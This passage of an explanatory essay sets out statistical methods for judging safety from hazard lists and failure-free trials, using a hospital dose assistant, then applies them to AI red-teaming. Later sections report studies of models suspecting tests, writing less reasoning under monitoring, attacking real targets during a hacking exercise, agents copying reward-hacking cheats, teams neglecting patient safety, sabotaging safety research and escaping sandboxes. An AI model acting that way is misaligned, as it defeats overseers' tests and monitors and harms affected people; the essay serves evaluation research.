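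Potts and colleagues used a slightly refined version of this method for the warfarin clinic and estimated a total of about 190 risks. The two teams had found roughly 110 between them, so by this estimate they had missed about 80. The estimated total depends heavily on what counts as the same risk. The researchers counted each partial match as half a match. Counting partial matches as full ones would lower the estimate to about 150, while ignoring them would raise it to about 260.

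The calculation also assumes that the teams worked independently, that they examined the same system, and that every hazard was equally easy to find. The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, 40 obvious and 60 obscure. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team lists 42 hazards, and 33 of them are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 53. Together the teams have found 51, so they would conclude that they had missed about two hazards, when they had missed 49.

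The teams in this example didn't influence each other. If they had also read the same papers, or asked the same language model for ideas, their lists would overlap even more, lowering the estimate further. A hazard that neither team could have imagined is on neither list, so it can't affect the estimate.

When two methods specialise in different kinds of hazard, their lists overlap little even if each is thorough within its specialism, so the estimate of the total number of hazards can be too high. But when two similar teams examine the same system, the estimate is more likely to be too low. A large overlap between their lists is then only weak evidence that they have found nearly everything, though a small overlap is good evidence that they have missed a lot.

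### Predictions scored against later incidents

Comparing hazard lists written before deployment with the incidents that followed would settle the question. For each of several new AI systems, separate teams would use FMEA, STPA or an unstructured workshop to list hazards, then give their dated lists to an outsider before release. A year or two later, people who didn't know which method had produced which list would check how many of the incidents each list had predicted, and how serious the missed ones were.

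If STPA predicted most of the serious incidents and FMEA didn't, people who want to start from the whole system would have the evidence they now lack. If every method missed most of them, the sceptics' case would be much stronger.

The nearest example again comes from radiotherapy. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a pilot in which staff linked new incident reports to an existing FMEA for more than 15 months, which helped them identify 16 more failure modes. Doing the same for AI would need detailed reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes a registry that requires reports to cover how an agent failed as well as the harm it did.

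Each team would have to name the cause and circumstances of every hazard it predicts, because a prediction as broad as "the model proposes a wrong dose" would match almost any incident. The scorers would also have to account for hazards that engineers removed because they were on a list. Suppose a system has 100 equally likely hazards, a team lists 80 of them, and the engineers remove 60 of those. That leaves 20 listed hazards and 20 unlisted ones, so about half the later incidents would come from unlisted hazards, even though the team had found 80% of the hazards. The scorers would therefore need a record of what the engineers changed and a way to judge whether each removed hazard had been real.

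## How much a record without failures shows

The hospital could also test the complete process on real orders, without relying on its list of hazards. Someone would recheck each approved dose before a nurse gave it and count the wrong ones. Finding none would be evidence even about causes nobody had listed, provided those causes had a chance to occur during the trial. But people who agree that the trial orders resemble later ones can still disagree about how strong a safety claim that result supports.

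### The rule of three

Suppose every order has the same probability p of ending in a wrong dose, and no order affects another. The chance of n orders without a wrong dose is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After 300 clean orders the upper bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The hospital's fault tree gave a rate of 5 in 100,000. To support that figure by testing, the hospital needs 3/0.00005 = 60,000 clean orders, which would take 20 days at 3,000 orders a day.

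Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a process with an error rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean trial. It is easily misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. To reach a conclusion of that kind, the hospital also needs an opinion about the rate from before the trial.

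The trial is also hard to pass. A process that errs in exactly 5 orders in 100,000 would average three wrong doses in 60,000 orders, so it has only a 5% chance of passing. For an even chance, its true error rate would have to be about 1.2 in 100,000. The hospital could plan to allow one wrong dose, but the trial would then need about 95,000 orders.

### The chance of another clean period

Managers may care less about a bound than about what will happen next. A Bayesian calculation can answer that, starting from a *prior*, which is an opinion about how likely each possible error rate is before the trial. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean orders, the chance that the next m orders will also be clean is

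∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If m equals n, the chance is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over one half. So after 20 clean days, the hospital has about an even chance of another 20. Its chance of a clean year is about 5%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, obtain the same result for software that runs continuously. Someone with no other reason for confidence must see the software run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of running another billion without failure.

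A uniform prior is a strange choice for a dose assistant because it makes an error rate above 50% as likely as one below. Littlewood and Strigini concede that the prior they use to represent ignorance is unrealistic too, so they also consider an observer with real prior beliefs. The software needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has completed 1,000 hours of testing without one. In one of their examples, the observer reaches the required 50% confidence, but the test added only four percentage points to the 46% the observer had beforehand.

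### What both results assume

The two results require that the orders are independent, the error rate stays constant, the trial contains the same mix of orders as later use, and somebody notices every wrong dose.

The last condition, that rechecking catches every wrong dose, is easy to overlook. If the person rechecking notices only half of the wrong doses, 60,000 apparently clean orders support a bound of 10 in 100,000, not 5. At two minutes an order, thoroughly rechecking 60,000 orders would also take 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for most pharmacists.

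In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) assume a constant failure rate because it is the easiest case. If the rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period, which takes even more testing.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, consider aircraft software with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software fails on average once every 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

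Littlewood and Strigini defend the target, though it sounds extravagant. Even if a critical system fails only once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing each bug as it is found and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures,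 it was 70 times. The bugs that caused frequent failures had appeared early, so the remaining ones took longer to find and fixing them improved reliability less.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that testers can run much faster than people use them. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can reach the aircraft target in 16 days. The dose assistant partly fits this exception. Its supplier could probably run the model on a million stored orders in a day or two, but a test of the complete process also needs the pharmacist, who can't work that fast, so it is limited to 3,000 orders a day.

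In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument and found that its basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but as tests get longer, the main doubt shifts from the number of runs to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the testing software detects wrong answers. They also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the level of confidence required.

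One practical response is to require less reliability from the software. The computerised protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was allowed up to one failure per 1,000 demands because the plant had other protections, including a hard-wired backup. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets this target takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini report in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022) that statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the system met it.

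The hospital could likewise require less reliability from the model and rely more on the pharmacists' table of maximum doses. But multiplying their failure rates would again assume that the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish such independence for programs that separate teams write to back each other up, at failure rates as low as one in a billion.

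### Whether these statistics suit software at all

Daniels and Tudor (2022) object to the whole approach in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, published in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body. They argue that most software doesn't have the same chance of success each time it runs, so formulas that assume a constant chance make people overconfident. One of their examples is a program that works until its counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. If the hospital's record system had this fault, a trial of 60,000 orders would end without a failure, and the system would fail less than two days later. Another example is a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day.

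Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that neither example meets the conditions for using the formulas. Each trial needs a defined starting state, a clear outcome and a fixed chance of failure that earlier trials don't affect. The counter carries information from one run to the next, so testers would have to reset it before each trial. No statistical model can justify confidence about an input that nobody has tried, such as the leap day. Littlewood and Strigini call omitting such dates a "textbook mistake". They think the assumptions are reasonable for a reactor's protection system, where demands may come a year apart.

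These replies are right about the statistics, but they don't fully answer the practical worry. The formula's result doesn't show whether its assumptions hold. To see that the trial breaks them, the hospital would have to know about the counter, and if it knew, it would fix the counter.

A language model that keeps no memory between orders starts each one in the same state, as Ladkin requires. It meets this condition better than many ordinary programs do, but an agent that writes notes for itself doesn't meet it, and neither does the record system around the dose assistant.

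Daniels and Tudor also point out that after any change to the software, testers have to start counting again unless they can justify keeping the old results. If the supplier updates the model every month, the hospital will spend 20 days testing each version and have ten days left to rely on the result.

Their alternative is to use formal proof wherever practicable, supported by testing. They work for two companies, one of which sells a tool for this. They also cite the record of the standard for aircraft software. In nearly 30 years, investigators had not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software built to this standard that failed to implement its own requirements. The record is impressive, but as Littlewood and Strigini reply, citing it is itself a statistical argument, and a loosely stated one. To apply it to the next aircraft, somebody would have to count the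 systems that had succeeded and show that they succeeded because they followed the standard. Both sides agree that testing can't demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure rate before a system enters service.

### Clean results in AI safety tests

The same arithmetic applies when AI developers test a model by *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test shows when it finds no such outputs. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a commercial security company, but the mathematics is elementary and recalculating the figures below gives the same results.

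If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, its chance of giving no harmful answers to 299 prompts is 0.99^299, or about 4.95%. Kaur calls this the probability of *false certification*. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to keep this probability below 5%. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, testers would need 2,995 prompts with no harmful answers, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has only 2,100 prompts.

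Developers often make a different claim, which is that a new model is safer than the last. Suppose the question is whether the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. After 520 clean prompts, the likelihood ratio is

(0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77.

A model with the higher failure rate would have no failures 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate would have none 77% of the time. Because both models would probably pass, the test hardly distinguishes between them. Somebody who was 50% sure that the model had the higher rate should still be about 44% sure after a test without failures.

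Many more prompts are needed to settle such a question:

| Clean prompts needed | Harm rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| To make the odds of this rate, rather than half of it, 10 times lower | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| To make those odds 100 times lower | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The appropriate row depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, Kaur's rule requires the bottom row. A developer could run 915 prompts in an afternoon, but 92,097 is close to the 100,000 that Kaur treats as a feasible maximum.

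Kaur also argues that a record without failures can be stronger evidence than a single failure. At a harm rate of 1%, finding no harmful outputs on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one. Both results favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three. When the rates compared are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a single harmful output favours the higher rate, but only by a factor of about 1.5.

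All these figures treat the prompts as independent, although test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree. With 25 prompts per family and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153. The hospital has the same problem, because one patient may account for many orders. If each patient had ten orders and ρ were 0.1, its 60,000 orders would be worth about 31,600, and the upper bound would rise from 5 to 9.5 in 100,000. (Kaur describes the correction as approximate.)

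Testers also have to say what they are counting. Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers therefore can't tell from the report how often a single response was harmful, which is what matters to a user.

### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A larger set of prompts isn't the only way to get stronger evidence. In general, if a test provokes harm from an unsafe model with probability q₁ and from a safe one with probability q₀, then n clean results multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by

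[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

In the example with 520 prompts, q₁ was 0.001 and q₀ was 0.0005, so each clean result lowered the odds that the model is unsafe by about one part in 2,000. Suppose a week-long campaign by a team of skilled attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. With ordinary prompts, the same change would take about 4,400 clean results. Two independent failed campaigns would reduce the odds by a factor of 81.

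Failed attacks are weak evidence of safety if the attackers succeed against safe models almost as often as against unsafe ones. If they succeed against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only 7.6, which is less than one failed campaign by the better team. If they succeed equally often against both, their failure is no evidence at all. Developers who publish only the success rate against unsafe models therefore leave out the rate against safe models, which readers also need to interpret a failed attack.

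Kaur invented these success rates for illustration. To measure q₁, testers need a model they already know is unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Measuring q₀ is harder, because somebody first has to establish that a model is safe. A developer could also easily exaggerate the number of trials. An attacker who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different attacker, or at least without the earlier results.

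A hospital could do the equivalent by planting difficult errors. Testing pharmacists on a thousand orders in which the model has overlooked a kidney result would show much more about how well they catch that mistake than a thousand ordinary orders, most of which contain no mistake. The test would not measure how well they catch mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

### Using only the beliefs people can defend

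The hospital could also need fewer clean orders if it had good reasons for confidence before the trial. A full prior requires an opinion about every possible error rate, which few people have. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a less demanding method, *conservative Bayesian inference*. Assessors state only the beliefs they can support with evidence. They then use the prior that, among all those that fit these beliefs, gives the safety claim the least support.

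Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most p = 5 in 100,000. Before the trial, its engineers have confidence θ that the rate is no higher than ε = 5 in 10 million, which is a hundred times better. Zhao and colleagues prove what the least favourable prior is. For a trial without failures, it puts all of θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because a process that is only slightly too dangerous is the one most likely to survive a trial. After n clean orders, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

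c = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Solving for n gives approximately

n = ln[(c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − θ)/θ)] / (p − ε).

The hospital's figures then come out as follows:

| Confidence before the trial | Clean orders needed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 104,000 | 35 |
| 50% | 59,000 | 20 |
| 90% | 15,000 | 5 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose makers want to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Under the rule of three, the car must drive 275 million miles without a death. Engineers who are already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver need only 69 million miles, while those who are 10% confident need 476 million.

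The method makes the role of prior belief clear. In the table's last row, the hospital needs no trial because it already had the confidence it wanted. The method can't support a claim stricter than ε, however long the trial, because nobody stated a belief about lower rates.

Which assumption is least favourable also depends on the question. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) ask how many uses without failure would justify a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will succeed. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then kept the probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three broad ranges of failure rate, but assumed the least favourable distribution within each range. The requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000 uses, depending on where they drew the ranges. The uniform prior,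 which looks neutral, had therefore reduced the required testing roughly tenfold.

A conservative prior doesn't protect assessors from other mistakes. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the results.

### What could justify confidence in a novel system

Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a self-driving car could come from simple safety components, much like the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Engineers could verify these by conventional methods, then check how many similar components, verified the same way, later turned out to have no dangerous faults.

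Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, explain why this kind of evidence is so valuable. If engineers are 90% sure that a program has no faults, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs. A low failure rate doesn't guarantee this over a long period. A system that fails on one flight in 10 million has only a 70% chance of completing, without a failure, the 3.6 million flights that one type of airliner might make in 30 years.

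They think a claim of perfection is plausible for a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a limit. The software that compares each dose with the pharmacists' table is almost exactly that kind of program. The hospital could reasonably be confident that the software will block every dose above the table's limit, as long as it gets the right weight. But nobody could plausibly claim that the language model has no faults.

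The developer's past success provides only modest support. Littlewood and Strigini apply the uniform prior to development methods. If all n systems produced by a method have succeeded, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose last ten models all met a demanding safety standard, that is 11/12, or about 92%. Few developers could justify even this figure, because they would first need to establish that each earlier model met the standard.

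Extremely strict claims are the hardest to support. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that for these claims, even the conservative method needs prior beliefs that strongly influence the result. Under the rule of three, a developer who wants to claim that a new model has less than a one in a million chance per year of causing a catastrophe would need three million years without one. Nearly all the confidence would have to come from other sources, and a novel system has little history to provide it.

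An earlier version of the same model is probably the best source, but even a small doubt that the new version is as safe can add a lot of testing. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then receives an update. If engineers are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. If they are 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. With the hospital's figures, a dose assistant that had passed its trial of 15,000 orders would need about 4,000 more after an update in the first case and about 37,000 in the second.

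## Whether tests and earlier models resemble the system in use

After an update, the hospital could reuse its old trial only to the extent that its engineers were sure the new dose assistant was no worse than the old one. Any use of a trial raises the similar question of whether the observed cases come from the same population as the ones that matter. Suppose the pharmacists check orders with unusual care while researchers are counting mistakes. The trial will describe those weeks accurately, and a longer trial would be more accurate, but neither would show how carefully the pharmacists work after the researchers have left.

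With AI, this resemblance is most often in doubt when a model can recognise a test, when developers test one agent but customers run many together, and when the evidence comes from an earlier model. Researchers published measurements of all three in 2026.

### Models that suspect a test

A valve's failure rate doesn't depend on whether an inspector is watching, but a language model's behavior might, because the test materials can contain signs of a test, such as an implausible company name or a password left in a convenient place. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's inference, right or wrong, that it may be under test.

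The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

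That figure is high, but considering a possibility doesn't mean believing it. The figure also doesn't show that the model behaves differently in use. A pharmacist who suspects that an order is a planted error may still check it like any other.

To see what is at stake, let s be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, a its rate of harmful actions in those runs, and b its rate in the others. Then

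overall rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

If a model does harm at the same rate whether or not it suspects a test, suspicion makes no difference. As an invented example of the opposite case, suppose the model never does harm when it suspects a test, but does harm in 5% of other runs. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the testers will measure a rate of 0.2%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, its rate in use will be 4.5%, more than twenty times the measured rate.

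Adding runs reduces ordinary sampling error but not this gap. After 1,000 runs without a harmful action, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of such actions. But the model suspected nothing in only about 40 of those runs, and those alone give a bound of 7.5%. Testers would need about 25,000 runs to bring that bound down to 0.3%. They would also need to know in which runs the model suspected nothing, and a model may suspect a test without writing so.

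### How suspicion changes behaviour

Models that suspect a test may behave better than they would in use, which makes them look safer than they are, or worse, which makes them look less safe. In 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Internet access was on, as was AISI's standard practice at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

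AISI's researchers later recreated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

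A model can wrongly believe it is in a test, and act on that belief while affecting real people. A developer who dismisses bad behaviour because the model "knew it was only a simulation" is assuming that the model can tell a simulation from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the procedure. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with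 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These figures are more useful than the 96% because they concern choices rather than passing thoughts. But as cheema points out, Anthropic's account gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Some of the choices might make the model more careful and others more reckless.

There is better evidence that observation affects how much models write. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI told its agents that a monitor was watching, they wrote noticeably less of their reasoning. Writing less is harmless in itself, but it leaves a monitor with less to read.

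### Tests that look more like real work

Testers can respond by making tests harder to recognise. AISI used Petri, an existing test framework, to build a simulated environment in which a coding agent appears to be at work inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often in this environment than with Petri alone. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used simulated scenarios of this kind to examine whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could distinguish evaluation from deployment.

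Even realistic tests leave doubt about how a model will behave in use. In later tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI called this encouraging but couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test. It had also tried only a limited number of scenarios.

AISI made a more direct check by testing whether models could tell records of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, from simulated runs. A model that can't tell them apart can't easily behave well only in tests. Even if models couldn't tell them apart, the result would cover only coding at one institute, and a hospital would need to repeat the comparison with records of its own orders.

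The most convincing study would compare the rate of misbehaviour predicted from tests with the rate in use. Researchers could begin with common faults, such as agents that report work as finished when it isn't. Before release, a developer would publish the rate it expected, and an outside group would later measure the rate in a random sample of real tasks. If the two rates agreed for several models in a row, developers could reasonably rely on the tests for those faults. If the rate in use were regularly three times the predicted rate, developers could still correct their predictions by that factor.

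Comparing fault rates in testing and in use is practical for common faults. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 6,700 runs in each setting to tell a rate of 4% from one of 5%, and about 235,000 to tell 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000. They could never make this comparison for catastrophes, so developers would have to argue separately that a resemblance found for common faults extends to the rarest and worst ones.

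### Cheating that spreads between agents

Even a test that no model could recognise as a test might involve a different number of agents from the system in use. Developers usually evaluate a single agent with a single user, while customers increasingly run groups of agents that build on one another's work.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests of the code was wrong. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test. Agents in teams shared a file that listed each member's previous submission and labelled it accepted or rejected.

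| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Even in the first round, when the file was empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid removed that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents cheated. Someone who tested agents one at a time, without that sentence, would have had little reason to expect either result.

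Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheat in each. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

These rates may not hold for other work. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. The cheating also didn't always last. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

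The effect also varied by model. It appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A group can also become less safe without any agent cheating. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

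No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the cost limit. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. Treating them alone brought the average cost to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

In some runs, one agent wrote the whole program. In others, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that all ran on the same model. The researchers compared the share of sepsis cases that the two kinds of program caught:

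| Model | Change when a team wrote the program (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 |

Because the two goals conflicted, programs that missed more cases also tended to save more money. The result therefore means only that the teams' programs gave patients' safety less weight than the same model gave it when working alone, not that the teams were worse at programming. On another of the study's tasks, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a team's good result on one task is a poor predictor of its result on another.

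Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program. When they found a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to somebody else. Each agent followed its instructions by keeping to its own part, which is often what a user wants. Carlucci and colleagues had found a similar problem in AI companies' public documents, which named no owner for some safety actions.

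Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy for the sepsis program was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent the authority to enforce them, including by changing other agents' code.

### What groups do to a fault tree

Suppose the hospital replaces its single checker with three AI agents, and a bad dose gets through only if all three approve it. Tested alone, each approves 2% of bad doses. If they fail independently, the probability that all three approve a bad dose is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million.

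If each agent can see the previous one's decision and repeats a wrong approval 44% of the time, the probability that all three wrongly approve becomes 0.02 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.0039. That is about 4 in 1,000, nearly 500 times higher than if they erred independently. Vaid's 2% and 44% describe cheating on programming problems, so this calculation only illustrates the size of the effect. In this example, the hospital would have badly underestimated the group's risk even though its single-agent tests were accurate.

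The beta factor doesn't fit this case well, because it represents a shared cause, but here one agent's failure makes the next agent's failure more likely. That probability depends on which agents see whose work, in what order, and how long the group has been running. An analyst could put these conditional probabilities in the tree, but someone would have to measure them on the group.

Diffusion of responsibility is a different problem, in which adding agents can make each one less useful. Suppose an agent working alone has a 50% chance of noticing a certain fault. If eight agents each kept that chance, all of them would miss the fault only 0.4% of the time. But if each relied on the others and its chance fell to 5%, they would all miss it 66% of the time, compared with 50% for one agent working alone.

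Influence between agents can also make a group safer. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. Warnings worked less well once the shared file had marked a cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents then still cheated after a warning.

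A hospital can find out how its own group of agents behaves by testing it at full size, with the same shared files and instructions as in use. It is harder to know whether small tests can predict how large groups behave. Researchers could measure how often one agent copies another in pairs, use that to predict the rate in a network of 256, and then run the network to check. If such predictions held for several kinds of real work, analysts could use them without testing every group in full. Vaid's results suggest that the predictions would have to account for details such as labels, since 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat in a team, but only 44% did so with a cheating neighbour in the unlabelled networks.

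### The argument from earlier models

A company may argue that its new model is safe because earlier versions were safe and the new one scores as well on the same tests. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a closely related kind of reasoning. When testers have no firm standard of correct behaviour, they often infer that a system is safe by showing that it is no worse than an existing one. Lee and colleagues note that this makes a safety case less deductive and more inductive and statistical. They add that the existing system may never have been formally certified.

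Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a more careful version of this argument. It claims that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, meaning that the model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It supports this claim with experience from earlier Anthropic models, but also with experiments in deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the models in question, and the results of its alignment tests.

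The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibilities that a model's behaviour changes suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Undetected evaluation awareness could weaken two of the supports, experience with earlier models and test results for the new ones, because Anthropic presumably learned about the earlier models partly from similar tests.

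After releasing earlier versions, a developer can also revise its claim that they were safe. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Whether a new model "scores as well" depends on the choice of score. Mythos Preview refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier models, but AISI found that it continued sabotage at roughly twice Opus 4.6's rate. Even on a single measure, the argument holds only if the same score goes with the same behaviour in both models (in Goodman's term, the score has to be projectible from one to the other). The hospital's two invented models showed how this can fail, because the higher-scoring one made fewer mistakes that pharmacists could notice.

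### Sandbox results for three Claude models

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and measured how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. These are the rates, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026):

| Model | Share of scenarios |
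|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) likewise reports a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests.

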